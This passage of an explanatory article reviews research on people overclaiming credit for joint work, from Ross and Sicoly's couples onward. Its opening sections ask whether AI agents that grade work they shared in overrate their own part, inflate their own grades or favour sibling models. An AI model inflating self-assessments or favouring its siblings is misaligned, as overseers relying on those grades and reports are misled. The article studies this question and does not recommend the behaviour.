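# Egocentric bias in credit for joint work, and whether AI agents show it when they grade their own contributions

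## Credit for joint work, and AI agents that grade it

Egocentric bias in credit for joint work is the tendency of people who produce something together to overrate their own part in it, whether the result is good or bad. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. The question of whether AI agents also show this bias now arises because developers put them to work in teams and often let them assess the team's work.

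Suppose two researchers have written a paper together, and a colleague privately asks each of them how much of the work was theirs. One answers 70% and the other 60%. The answers add up to 130%, so at least one of them is too high. Ross and Sicoly opened *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (1979), the paper that began this line of research, with a similar situation in which two collaborators face the question of whose name should go first. Four decades later, the opinion piece *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* reported that authors of published papers overestimate their share, whatever their place in the list of names.

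Each answer is a claim to a credit share, which is the fraction of a joint result that someone assigns to one contributor. Overclaiming means claiming a larger credit share than one's contribution warrants. The warranted share is hard to determine because nobody records who contributed what to a paper, so researchers usually add up the claims instead. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work*, explain that the members of a group cannot be responsible for more than 100% of its output, yet their claims routinely sum to more. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, likewise describe group members who together believe they did more of the total than is logically possible.

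The sum measures something quite specific. Write c₁ and c₂ for the two claims and w₁ and w₂ for the shares that the contributions warrant. The warranted shares add up to 100%, so

(c₁ − w₁) + (c₂ − w₂) = c₁ + c₂ − 100%.

The excess over 100%, here 30 points, is therefore the total of the individual errors whatever the true split was, but it does not show who made them. If the researchers did equal work, one overclaims by 20 points and the other by 10. If the true split was 70 to 30, the researcher who said 70% is right and the co-author claimed twice their true share. Errors can also cancel, since claims of 70% and 30% add up to 100% even if the work was equal. The test also works only if both people are answering the same question. If one put in 70% of the hours and the other had 60% of the ideas, both claims can be true.

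### A pipeline of agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, calls tools such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the results, and continues until it finishes. A pipeline is a set of AI agents that work on one task in turn, each passing its output to the next. In a simple pipeline for writing software, a planner turns a request into a specification, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer looks for faults.

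In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a working system in which three AI agents built software together. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it. The agents communicated by writing files for each other to read. Given a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games, the planner specified 16 features over ten rounds of work, and the third round alone had 27 criteria to meet. A person could play the resulting game. As with co-authors of a paper, it is unclear how much credit each agent should get. The planner wrote no code but added sound effects and music to the specification, and the evaluator built none of the program but found bugs that the generator had left in.

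No agent in such a pipeline has the whole history in front of it. A context window is the text a model can see when it produces an answer: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of the tools it has called. Each agent has its own. In the simple software pipeline the windows might look like this:

| Agent | In its context window | Usually missing from it |
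| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | The user's request and its own drafts of the plan | The code and the failed attempts behind it |
| Coder | The final plan, the files it opened, its own edits and test runs | The options that the planner dropped |
| Reviewer | The plan, the finished code and its own checks | The planner's drafts and the coder's dead ends |

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build teams of agents, describes what information passes between those agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts for part of a task. Unless it begins as a copy of the parent's conversation, a subagent starts with its own instructions, the parent's description of the subtask, any project-wide instruction file and the definitions of its tools. It does not receive the parent's conversation or the results of the parent's tool calls. Only the subagent's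 final message goes back to the parent, so a subagent can read dozens of files and return one short summary. If someone later asks the parent to estimate its share of the credit, the parent's context window may contain its own work step by step but only one message about the subagent's work.

Agents with separate context windows can still run on the same model. Rajasekaran built the first version of the pipeline on one model, Claude Opus 4.5. A sibling agent is another agent in the pipeline that runs on the same model or on one from the same family. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, picks the model best suited to each role, and found that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex. Both are OpenAI models, so if a pipeline used one to plan and the other to code, the two agents would be siblings.

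This makes it ambiguous which work is an agent's "own." Suppose a coding agent and a reviewing agent run on the same model. The reviewer's context window contains no record of writing the code, so in that sense the work is someone else's. But the same model wrote the code and is now reviewing it. A bias that depends on the record in the context window would affect only the coder, but a bias that depends on the model's preference for certain kinds of code would affect both agents.

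Developers grade the result with judges and verifiers. A judge is a language model that scores outputs. A verifier is a check that does not depend on any agent's opinion, such as a test suite, which runs the program and compares what it does with what it should do. Rajasekaran gives page layout as a case where no verifier exists, because whether a layout feels polished is a judgement call.

The distinction between the two can be unclear. The evaluator in Rajasekaran's pipeline operated the real application before scoring it, but it was still a judge because a model assigned the grade. A test suite is only as independent as the choice of tests, so if the coder writes them, they reflect the coder's opinion of what matters. Even a flawless verifier grades the joint result, so a passing test suite shows that the program works but not how much the planner contributed.

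### Where agents grade work they had a part in

A judge from outside the pipeline assesses work that others did, but developers often have an agent assess its own work.

The most familiar case is an agent that reviews its own output. GitHub, which hosts software projects, announced in early 2026 that its Copilot coding agent now reviews its own changes before it opens a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project. The practical benefit is that the agent can fix problems before a human reviewer sees them, as it did in one session when it found that some of its code was needlessly complicated. The risk is that the agent misses a problem and the human reviewer receives the code as having already passed a check.

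Agents also write reports at the end of a task. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system that Cursor used to build an experimental web browser. Each worker agent finishes by writing a single handoff to the planner that requested the work, covering what it did, its concerns and any deviations. Anyone who audits the pipeline afterwards may also have to rely on such reports. A worker in this system can describe its own part in detail, but it has very little basis for saying how large that part was, because it has no knowledge of the larger system and does not communicate with other workers.

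The remaining place is training, where a generous grade probably does the most damage. In reinforcement learning, each answer a model produces gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Verifiers can supply the rewards for mathematics or code. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a set-up in which the same network produces the answers and judges them. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, go further and have one model design the training tasks, check them, score the answers and learn from the scores. They call the checking steps "verifiers", but in most of these steps the model gives its opinion, which makes them judges in the sense above.

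The scores in those two systems rate the quality of an answer. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes a method in which two agents instead score their own and each other's contributions, and the scores shift part of the reward between them.

### Three separate questions

When agents grade work they had a part in, the question of whether they are biased towards themselves combines three questions that call for different measurements.

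*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) asks each agent in a pair what share of a joint outcome, good or bad, was its own, which is nearly the same question the colleague asked the co-authors. Each answer is a fraction of a fixed total, so adding up the claims can show overstatement in agents as it does in people, with the same limits.

**Does an agent overrate the quality of its own work?** An agent grades its work with a score, such as 8 out of 10 for a piece of code, and these scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. A planner, a coder and a reviewer can each give their own output 9 out of 10, and all of them may be right. To find an error, an investigator needs a verifier, or at least a judge that had no part in the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, distinguish two possibilities. A model may favour its own outputs over the alternatives,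 perhaps because of their style, or it may rate the same action differently when the conversation presents that action as its own. The text is identical in the second case, so style cannot explain the change.

**Does an agent favour its siblings?** An agent favours a sibling if it gives the sibling a higher grade or a larger share of the credit than it gives an unrelated model whose work is equally good. Rajasekaran noticed that a separate evaluator was still inclined to be generous towards text that language models had written, but an evaluator that is equally generous to every model gives its siblings no advantage.

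The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose a planner and a coder contributed equally to a program that deserves 5 out of 10. The coder overclaims if it puts its own share at 80%, even if it accurately grades the program at 5. If it instead grades the program at 9 and puts its own share at 50%, it inflates the grade without overclaiming.

Favouring siblings can work against overclaiming. When an agent divides 100% of the credit among the members of a team, each point it adds to its own share comes out of a partner's, so if all its partners are siblings, overclaiming reduces the siblings' credit. In a mixed team, an agent can favour a sibling without changing its own share. Suppose a planner deserves 40% of the credit, and a sibling coder and an unrelated reviewer deserve 30% each. If the planner reports 40% for itself, 45% for the coder and 15% for the reviewer, its claim about itself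 is correct. An investigator who collected only the agents' claims about themselves would miss the planner's favouritism towards the coder.

Converting grades to shares of credit can similarly hide inflation. Suppose a coder and its sibling planner each did work worth 4 out of 10, and the coder gives both an 8. Both grades are twice what they should be, but the coder's share of the credit is still one half. If the coder inflates only its own grade, its share rises to two thirds.

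Ross and Sicoly described a bias in the share of joint work that people credit to themselves. This bias is a reason to check whether AI agents overclaim their share, but a much weaker reason to expect them to inflate their grades or favour their siblings.

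## Ross and Sicoly's experiments on overclaimed credit

Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, expected people to recall their own contributions to a joint effort more readily than their partners' contributions, and to accept more responsibility for the result than their partners gave them. The participants in their five experiments included existing discussion groups, married couples (the source of the best-known result), basketball teams and groups assembled in the laboratory. In the discussion and laboratory groups, members accepted more responsibility than the other members gave them, and they recalled their own contributions more often.

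### Adding up the claims of 37 couples

Ross and Sicoly recruited 37 married couples living in student residences. Husband and wife separately filled in a questionnaire about 20 activities. Most were chores and decisions, such as making breakfast, shopping for groceries and deciding how to spend money, but the list also included causing arguments, making the house messy and irritating one's spouse. For each activity, each spouse marked a 150-millimetre line running from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband" to show who was responsible.

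A mark divides the 150-millimetre line into two lengths, one for each spouse. For each activity, Ross and Sicoly added the length the wife gave herself on her questionnaire to the length the husband gave himself on his, then subtracted 150. For example, if she gave herself 90 millimetres for the shopping and he gave himself 70, the total would be 160, an excess of 10. Ross and Sicoly then averaged each couple's excess over all the activities.

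Each spouse's answer always adds up to 100%, because the mark divides one line between the two of them. So the excess can't come from people forgetting that shares have a fixed total. It arises because each spouse puts the mark closer to their own end of the line than their partner puts it.

The average excess was above zero for 27 of the 37 couples. Across all couples it was only 4.67 millimetres, or about 3% of the line, which is why *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) gives the couples' total as 103%. If both spouses overclaimed equally, each did so by only about one and a half percentage points. Most marks were close to the middle of the line, so there was little room for a large excess.

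### Blame as well as credit

The couples overclaimed on 16 of the 20 activities, including some undesirable ones. Both spouses tended to say they caused more of the arguments than their partner thought they did.

This result separates egocentric bias from self-serving asymmetry, the tendency to claim more responsibility for successes than for failures. If both spouses only wanted to look good, they would each claim too much of the cooking and too little of the arguing, so their claims would add up to more than 100% for the cooking and less than 100% for the arguing. Egocentric bias predicts a total above 100% for both.

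People can have an egocentric bias and a self-serving bias at once. Suppose two partners each claim 60% of the responsibility for a success and 55% for a failure. Their claims total more than 100% in both cases, which shows an egocentric bias, and each partner claims less responsibility for the failure than for the success, which shows a self-serving bias. An investigator who asked only about successes could not tell whether the partners had one bias or both.

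Ross and Sicoly found signs of both. Their laboratory participants claimed less responsibility after an unsuccessful group effort than after a successful one. When the basketball players described a turning point in a recent game and explained why their team had won or lost, they tended to cite their own team's actions, after losses as well as wins. That fits an egocentric bias, but it is weaker evidence than the couples' marks, because the players were not dividing a fixed total and knew more about their own team's play than about their opponents'.

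Later papers report mixed results on failure. Caruso and colleagues cite 1999 experiments by Kruger and Gilovich in which people overestimated their contributions to negative outcomes as well as positive ones. But *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, by Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, describes a 1973 experiment by Wolosin, Sherman and Till in which participants divided 100 points of responsibility between themselves, a partner and the situation. After a success, they gave themselves 39 points and the partner 33. After a failure, they gave themselves 33 and the partner 37, taking less of the blame than they gave their partners, which is the opposite of what the spouses did with arguments.

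In their own experiment, Forsyth and colleagues told some student groups that they had scored in the top 10% on a test of group ability and others that they were in the bottom 20%, whatever their real performance. Members of pairs gave their partner more responsibility after failure than after success, but members of four-person groups tended to take the blame.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the participants were judging different things. Irritating one's spouse is an act that a person can remember, whereas a low score on a group test is an outcome that may not result from any particular act.

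### What people recalled

After marking the lines, the spouses wrote down examples of each partner's contributions to the activities. They gave an average of 10.9 examples of their own contributions and 8.1 of their spouse's. Couples who favoured their own contributions more strongly in these lists also tended to overclaim more, with a correlation of 0.50. The examples of their own contributions were no longer than those of their spouse's, so the difference was in how many contributions came to mind.

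A correlation like this may arise because people claim more credit when they recall more of what they did, or because they start with the belief that they do most of the work and then list examples to support it.

Ross and Sicoly ran an experiment in which they influenced what people recalled. They asked psychology graduate students to recall the research they had done with a supervisor for their undergraduate thesis. Some students first listed their own contributions, and others first listed the supervisor's. Those who had listed their own then gave the supervisor about a sixth of the responsibility, while those who had listed the supervisor's gave about a third. Ross and Sicoly assigned the lists at random, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a real difference in how much the supervisors had done.

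The experiment shows that what people have just recalled can change the share they claim. It doesn't show which group of students was closer to the truth, because Ross and Sicoly had no independent measure of what the supervisors did. It also doesn't show that recall accounts for all of the couples' overclaiming. Psychologists still debate how much of overclaiming comes from memory and how much from motive.

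### Checking claims against a measured contribution

Adding up each couple's estimates could not show which spouse had overclaimed, or whether both meant the same thing by "responsibility". More recent experiments deal with these problems by measuring contributions and paying people for accurate estimates.

Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023), in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, had 291 online workers solve riddles in groups of three over text chat. Each participant then divided 100% of the credit among the three members. Other workers, who had not taken part, read the chats and submitted answers and divided the credit too. Participants could earn up to a dollar for claiming a share that matched the average share these outside raters gave them, so inflating their claim cost them money.

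On average, participants claimed 51% of the credit, while the raters gave them 33%. About 70% of participants claimed more than the raters gave them. The raters gave over half of the credit to only 26% of participants, but 54% claimed that much.

The raters could not see what anyone was thinking, so they may have missed someone who worked out the answer before typing anything. But the shares in a group of three must average a third, so the average claim would still be too high even if the raters had misjudged every group.

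The participants could also read the transcript of their own chat while they made their claims, so they overclaimed with much the same record as the raters had.

Participants were better at ranking the members than at assigning percentages. Only 36% claimed a higher rank than the raters gave them. Even those who got their own rank right claimed an average of 21 percentage points too much credit. Many participants gave themselves either all of the credit or none, perhaps because a single idea can solve a riddle.

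Lepper and colleagues tested whether overclaiming is just general overconfidence by giving the participants a science quiz and asking them to guess their scores. Most guessed too high, but these people did not overclaim credit for the riddles any more than the others did.

In a second task, Lepper and colleagues measured contributions by counting correct answers instead of using raters' opinions. Groups of three participants from a university laboratory added up squares of nine small numbers. One member at a time could submit answers, and the other two could vote to skip that person. Each member's contribution was the percentage of the group's correct squares that this member had solved. The average contribution was again a third, but participants claimed between 41% and 44% on average, depending on whether they answered three days later and whether they discussed their contributions first.

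These participants may have been counting something other than solved squares, such as encouragement or good decisions about whom to skip. Lepper and colleagues therefore also asked what percentage of the group's squares the participant had solved. The average guesses were still above 40%. However, in two of the three versions of the experiment, fewer than half of the participants guessed too high, and some large overestimates pulled up the average.

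### Mistaken belief and deliberate exaggeration

An inflated claim can be an honest mistake or a deliberate attempt to get more credit. In *Borrowed Plumes*, Kinnl, Möller and Walter (2023) separated the two by changing what people were paid for.

Pairs of online participants took turns moving the tiles of a sliding puzzle, with two minutes to put eight numbered tiles in order. A good move brings the puzzle one step closer to the solution, and a bad move takes it one step further away. For a solved puzzle, one player's contribution is

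(own good moves − own bad moves) ÷ (team's good moves − team's bad moves) × 100%.

Suppose a pair takes ten moves to solve a puzzle that needs six. If one player makes five good moves and the other makes three good moves and two bad ones, their contributions are 5/6 (83%) and 1/6 (17%). The players knew the formula but had no time to keep count during the game.

Kinnl and colleagues then asked for claims under three payment schemes, with different participants in each:

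| What earned a larger bonus | Effect of a high claim on the partner | Average claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A claim close to the true contribution | None | 55% |
| A higher claim | None | 67% |
| A higher claim | The partner's bonus shrinks | 58% |

When participants earned more by being honest, they still overestimated their contribution by 6.1 percentage points on average, which is the part of overclaiming that comes from mistaken belief. When they earned more by claiming more and their partner lost nothing, claims rose by a further 11.4 points after adjustment for actual contribution, so roughly a third of the excess was mistaken belief and the rest was exaggeration. When a high claim took money from the partner, exaggeration added only 2.7 points, so most of the excess was mistaken belief.

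Each person made claims under only one scheme, so these figures are group averages, and Kinnl and colleagues could not say how much any individual exaggerated. People differed widely. In the first round, about 27% of men and 20% of women claimed all the credit when a higher claim paid more and the partner lost nothing, compared with only 3% of people when honesty paid. If the extra people who claimed all the credit would otherwise have claimed about 55%, they alone would have raised the average by about nine points. Much of the exaggeration therefore came from this minority. Men and women had equally inflated beliefs about their contributions, but men exaggerated more in their claims.

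Mistaken beliefs were also uneven, with overestimates coming mainly from people who had contributed less than half. Claims had little to do with actual contributions (the correlation was 0.12 across the three schemes), and when honesty was rewarded, about 40% of participants averaged a claim of exactly 50%. If one partner did 20% of the work, the other did 80%, and both claim half, the first overclaims by 30 points and the second underclaims by 30. Guessing near the middle therefore helps to explain who overestimated, but it can't explain why estimates were too high on average, because the two errors cancel out within a pair.

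When honesty paid, claims for unsolved puzzles were 11 points lower among men and about 9 points lower among women than claims for solved ones. Subtracting this from the 55% average for solved puzzles leaves about 45%, so two partners' claims about a failure would add up to only about 90%. This looks like a self-serving asymmetry without any egocentric bias about failures. But the wording may be partly responsible, because the question asked about a contribution "to solving the puzzle", and someone whose team never solved it could reasonably give a low number without denying any blame.

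The result also depended on whether the claim decided how to split a bonus with the partner. When it did, men claimed about 7 points more after a failure than after a success, while women claimed about the same after both. A higher claim brought a larger share of the bonus, so it is hard to read as an admission of fault.

### Co-authors

Academic papers are harder to study than puzzles because there is no count of good and bad moves. Caruso and colleagues surveyed researchers who had co-written 145 articles in management and applied psychology journals. Each article had three to six authors. In one version of the survey, respondents stated what percentage of the work they had done. According to Schroeder, the percentages for each article added up to 140% on average.

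That total is less reliable than the couples' 103%, because many authors did not reply. Nearly half of the first and second authors replied, but only 32% of third authors and 10% of fourth authors did, and no sixth author did. Many papers therefore lacked a complete set of claims to add up.

*Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) used far more data, with 46,910 claims from applicants to two Canadian research funding programmes. Applicants had to choose a ten-point range for their contribution to each paper on their publication list. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed an average of 79% and second authors 49%, for a total of 128%. On papers with three authors, the averages were 77%, 41% and 37%, for a total of 155%.

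Donner and Vincent-Lamarre take these totals as confirmation of overclaiming. They are probably right that researchers overclaim, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The first and second authors in the data generally wrote different papers, so the totals combine average claims rather than the claims of actual coauthors. The applicants were also early-career researchers. A doctoral student who is first author may have done more of the work than a typical first author, in which case even accurate shares in this sample would not add up to 100%. The claims were confidential but formed part of a funding application, so, given the puzzle experiment, some of the excess was probably deliberate.

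### Larger groups

The studies so far produced very different totals. Where a study reported an average claim, multiplying it by the number of people in the group gives the total:

| Study | Group | Total of the claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ross and Sicoly | Married couples | 103% |
| Kinnl and colleagues, when honesty paid | Pairs solving a puzzle | 111% |
| Lepper and colleagues, sums | Groups of three | 122% to 133% |
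| Lepper and colleagues, riddles | Groups of three | 153% |
| Donner and Vincent-Lamarre | Papers with two authors | 128% |
| Donner and Vincent-Lamarre | Papers with three authors | 155% |

Pairs tend to have lower totals than groups of three, but these studies also differ in their tasks, participants and how the question was asked. To isolate the effect of group size, an experimenter has to vary the size while keeping the task the same.

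At a science museum in Chicago, Schroeder and colleagues randomly assigned 339 visitors to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as many times as possible in a minute. The shares of credit that members claimed added up to 104% in teams of three and almost 114% in teams of six.

A larger team can have a larger total just because more people add small errors, so the total has to be divided by team size to compare how much each person overclaims. Members of the three-person teams claimed just under 35% on average, compared with an average true share of 33.3%, while members of the six-person teams claimed 19%, compared with 16.7%. The average person therefore overclaimed by about 1.3 points in the smaller teams and 2.3 points in the larger ones, even though the true shares were smaller in the larger teams.

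The other three experiments by the same researchers had similar results but are easier to question. In one, the credit claimed by members of study groups on a business course added up to more than 140% in groups of eight or more. These groups already existed, so the large and small ones may have differed in ways other than size. In another, 1,962 people each recalled a group they had belonged to, and the estimated totals were 141% for small groups and 171% for large ones. The researchers had only one person's memory of each group, and people may remember best the groups in which they did a lot.

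In the fourth experiment, a reanalysis of the survey of co-authors, claimed credit totalled 205% for papers with three authors and 261% for papers with six. These totals are based on first authors' claims, so they probably overstate what the whole team would have claimed. A total of 205% is an average of 68% for each of three authors. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre's applicants claimed more than that as first authors, but only around 40% as second or third authors.

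Forsyth and colleagues obtained a different result with groups of two, four, six and eight students. Each student divided 100 points of responsibility among all the members, whom the questionnaire listed by letter. As group size increased, the share students gave themselves fell roughly in proportion, so overclaiming could not have grown much. But when students rated each member's contribution from 1 to 5, they generally rated their own higher than the others'.

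The form of the question may explain part of this difference. In the handgrip experiment, the total was highest, at almost 123%, in six-person teams whose members estimated only their own share. Forsyth's students had to give points to every member, so they could not ignore the others. But dividing a fixed total doesn't always prevent overclaiming. The participants who solved riddles also had to divide 100% among three people, and they gave themselves about half.

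## Why people overclaim: recall, active production and motive

People who gave themselves half the credit for a riddle they solved in a group of three may have remembered their own guesses best. They may also have wanted to look clever, or not known what the others were thinking. Psychologists have defended all three kinds of explanation, which lead to different predictions about when overclaiming should disappear.

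### Ease of recall

Ross and Sicoly explained overclaiming mainly by availability, which is how easily examples of something come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people use this ease to judge how common something is. For example, someone might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. This often works because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but ease of recall also depends on other things.

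In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. Of the participants, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. Paying people for accurate answers in another version of the study made no difference.

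Applied to joint work, the argument has three premises:

1. People recall their own contributions more easily than other people's.
2. They judge how much someone contributed by how easily they recall examples.
3. They don't allow for the other reasons why their own contributions come to mind, such as having been present for all of them.

If all three are true, an honest person with no wish for extra credit will still overclaim.

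The lists of examples that Ross and Sicoly's couples wrote support the first premise. But the couples can't have turned those lists directly into claims. If spouses had claimed credit in proportion to their own examples, which averaged 10.9 out of 19, the average claim would have been about 57% and the couple's combined total about 115%, well above the actual 103%. Either the spouses corrected for most of the imbalance in their memories, or they weren't counting examples.

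The number of examples people recall and how easily they recall them can affect their view of themselves differently. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two effects by asking some people for six examples of their own assertive behaviour and others for 12. Those asked for 12 rated themselves as less assertive, although they had listed more examples.

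Caruso and colleagues asked 101 people in a Harvard dining hall to think of a group project, list either three or ten of their own contributions to it, and then estimate their share of the work. Multiplied by group size, the claimed shares averaged 164% for people who listed three contributions and 135% for those who listed ten.

This is hard to explain if people simply add up what they remember, and it fits the idea that they judge by how easily examples come to mind. However, someone's tenth example is probably more trivial than their third, so weaker examples may also have lowered the claims. Running out of examples after six also gives a person real evidence about how much they did.

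Fiedler (1983), in *On the Testability of the Availability Heuristic*, used reaction times to check whether people recall examples at all when they judge who does more. If they do, they should take longer to judge activities whose examples come to mind slowly. Judging an activity should also speed up later recall of examples, because the person has just thought of some. Fiedler found only a weak relation between judgment time and recall time, and judging first did not speed up recall in the expected way.

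Defenders of availability can reply that people can sense how easy recall would be without recalling anything, much as they can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it. Tversky and Kahneman had already suggested this. But if recall need not take place, reaction times can't refute the explanation, which makes it harder to test. The spouses may also have simply reported a settled opinion about who does the cooking.

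### Greenwald's "totalitarian ego"

In *The Totalitarian Ego* (1980), Anthony Greenwald, a psychologist then at Ohio State University, treats overclaiming as one of several ways people distort their own past. He compares the self to a historian who revises the record, and describes three biases.

Egocentricity is seeing oneself as more central to events than one is. Greenwald's examples include Ross and Sicoly's results, and experiments in which people believed they could influence chance outcomes, such as whether a lottery ticket would win.

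The second bias is self-serving asymmetry, taking credit for success but not for failure. Greenwald calls it "beneffectance", a word he made up from "beneficence" and "effectance" (competence).

Cognitive conservatism is resistance to changing one's mind, and it includes revising a memory so that no change seems to have happened. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinion on how much control students should have over the curriculum. Their opinions shifted by about 10 points on a 60-point scale. When they recalled the opinion they had given a week earlier, they were wrong by about the same amount, so they remembered having held the new opinion all along.

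Greenwald also cites experiments in which people selectively recalled information that fitted what they already expected of themselves. The couples' lopsided lists could therefore result from their beliefs about who did more, rather than cause them.

When joint work goes badly, egocentricity leads people to accept more of the blame, while beneffectance leads them to accept less. Greenwald defines egocentricity the same way for good and bad outcomes, but gives no rule for which bias is stronger.

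### Remembering what one has made

People remember information better when they took an active part in generating it. Greenwald describes this effect of active production as robust, and it is his most useful point on the question of credit. In one experiment he cites, by Slamecka and Graf (1978), participants either read a word pair such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw "rapid" with only the first letter of the second word and supplied the rest. They later remembered the words they had supplied better than the words they had read.

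If people remember ideas they produced better than ideas they heard, their memories could favor their own contributions even if everyone was in the room the whole time. Suppose three people each propose five ideas at a meeting and hear ten from the others. If each later remembers four of their own ideas and five of the others', their own ideas will make up 4/9, or 44%, of what they remember. Claims based on those memories would add up to 133%.

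Greenwald also cites Brenner's finding that people who take turns performing in a group remember little of what others did just before and after them. At a meeting, people might forget the remark that prompted their idea.

These experiments measured memory, not claims of credit. Better memory would explain larger claims only if people judge contributions by what they recall. Active production therefore supports the first premise of the availability argument, and Fiedler's results challenge the explanation from active production as much as they challenge the rest of that argument.

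### Evidence and analogy in Greenwald's theory

Greenwald argues more broadly that the three biases persist because they preserve the organisation of a person's knowledge, though most of the support for this is analogy.

Memory can be compared to a library, which has to keep acquiring books and keep the same cataloguing scheme so that readers can find what it already holds. In Greenwald's account, people who relate new information to themselves keep adding to a single collection, and people who keep their old categories can find what they stored earlier. Reorganising everything whenever a better scheme came along might take more work than it was worth.

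The other comparisons are with George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which the ruling party rewrites old records so that it appears never to have been wrong, and with Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which a failed experiment discredits the scientist rather than the theory.

These comparisons make it plausible that such biases could hold a body of knowledge together, but they are not evidence that the biases do this in people. Greenwald points out that the comparison with totalitarian states fails in one respect, because such states rely on terror and the self has no equivalent. He also takes the biases' prevalence as a sign that they are useful, so it can't count as separate evidence of their usefulness.

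If the biases belong to the self, as the theory holds, they should grow when an outcome matters more to the person. Greenwald reports good evidence of this for beneffectance and some for conservatism. For egocentricity, the bias most relevant to overclaiming, he says nobody had yet studied whether higher stakes lead people to exaggerate their part in causing events.

The evidence that the biases are useful is also thin. Greenwald cites a study in which depressed people's self-ratings matched observers' ratings more closely than other people's self-ratings did. An inflated self-view might therefore help people persevere, but he says this needs more research.

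### The wish to look or feel good

The motive explanation assumes that people want to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them. Claiming a large part in a success serves both aims. If these desires affect what people believe or report, people will overclaim even if they remember everyone's work equally well.

An experiment by Johnston (1967), which Greenwald describes, looks like a clear case. Participants believed they were working in pairs on a test of skill, and Johnston gave them only a joint score. They accepted credit for good scores and assigned most of the blame for poor ones to their partner. When the score was average, they tended to assume they had done better than average and their partner worse.

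In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross, who later worked with Sicoly, reviewed the evidence of this kind and argued that much of it needed no motive. They found some support for the idea that people take extra credit for success, but very little for the idea that they deny responsibility for failure to protect themselves. They also gave three other reasons why people might take extra credit:

- People usually expect to succeed, and it is natural to put an expected result down to one's own actions and a surprising one down to something else.
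- Someone whose results improve as they try harder can see a connection between the two, but someone who fails whatever they do sees none.
- People misjudge how much control they have, because they pay most attention to the occasions when they got the result they wanted.

These reasons are hard to separate from a motive. Greenwald observed that his students tended to regard an exam as a good measure of their ability if they had done well, and to blame the exam or the instructor if they had done badly. They may have been protecting their pride, but a student who does badly after doing well on every previous test also has a good reason to suspect the exam.

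Researchers who defended the motive explanation replied with experiments that varied how much the outcome mattered to people. Greenwald cites several, including one that Miller himself published in 1976, in which people favoured themselves more when the result was more important. People's expectation of success does not obviously explain this. They may try harder at important tasks and so expect more success, but an experimenter can rule that out by telling them how much a test matters only after they finish it.

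In another reply, Barry Schlenker and Rowland Miller (1977) found a strong bias even when the feedback to the group gave members enough information to judge their own performance more accurately, so a lack of information can't have been the whole cause.

Bradley's 1978 review added that accepting blame can also help a person's image, for example when others would see through an excuse. This explains why people sometimes blame themselves, but it makes the motive explanation harder to refute, because both accepting and denying blame would fit it.

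A later review by Tetlock and Levi called the debate inconclusive in its title. Greenwald argued that the two kinds of cause can operate together. For example, Caruso and colleagues note that a wish to see oneself in a good light can influence which memories a person looks for. An experiment that shows an effect of recall therefore doesn't rule out motive.

People can sincerely believe their overclaims and still be motivated by a wish to see themselves favorably. PsyPost, a psychology news site, quotes Schroeder as saying that people are surprised by how much overclaiming occurs and think their own reports are accurate. The sliding-puzzle players who overestimated their contributions even when they were paid for accuracy were probably sincere too.

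### Reasonable inference from lopsided information

People might overclaim even when their memory is accurate and they have no wish for credit. They see all of their own work but only some of their colleagues' work, so they can reason well from what they saw and still claim too much.

Suppose n people do equal amounts of work. Each sees all of their own work and a fraction q of everyone else's, and assumes that this is all there was. Each person then claims

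1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1)q),

and the claims add up to n times that. If everyone sees 80% of what each colleague does, the total is 111% for a pair, 115% for a team of three and 120% for a team of six. The total grows with the size of the team even though people see just as much of each colleague's work.

This growth is too small to explain the handgrip experiment at the Chicago museum. In teams of three, members' claims added up to 104%, which implies that they took account of about 94% of each teammate's work. At the same rate, claims in teams of six would have added up to 105%, but they actually added up to almost 114%. On this model, members of larger teams must also have taken account of less of each teammate's work, about 85%.

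The inference is reasonable only if people have no idea how much they missed. Someone who knows they saw four-fifths of a partner's work can divide what they saw by 0.8 to get the total. It is hard to know exactly how much one missed, but most people know they missed something, so making no allowance for it is still a mistake.

In this explanation, the imbalance arises before recall, because people don't see everything their partner does. A husband who never saw his wife book the dentist has no memory of it to recall. If he saw it but doesn't think of it, as the availability explanation assumes, a reminder would help.

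*On the Genesis of Inflated (and Deflated) Judgments of Responsibility* (2006) reports that people estimating their share of joint work focus on their own part and give less consideration to others. As its title indicates, their estimates can be too low as well as too high. For example, a person who thinks only "I hardly did anything" may claim too little of a job to which nobody contributed much. Neither a wish for credit nor overlooking some of the others' work would produce that error, because both would raise the estimate.

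### Asking people to consider everyone's work

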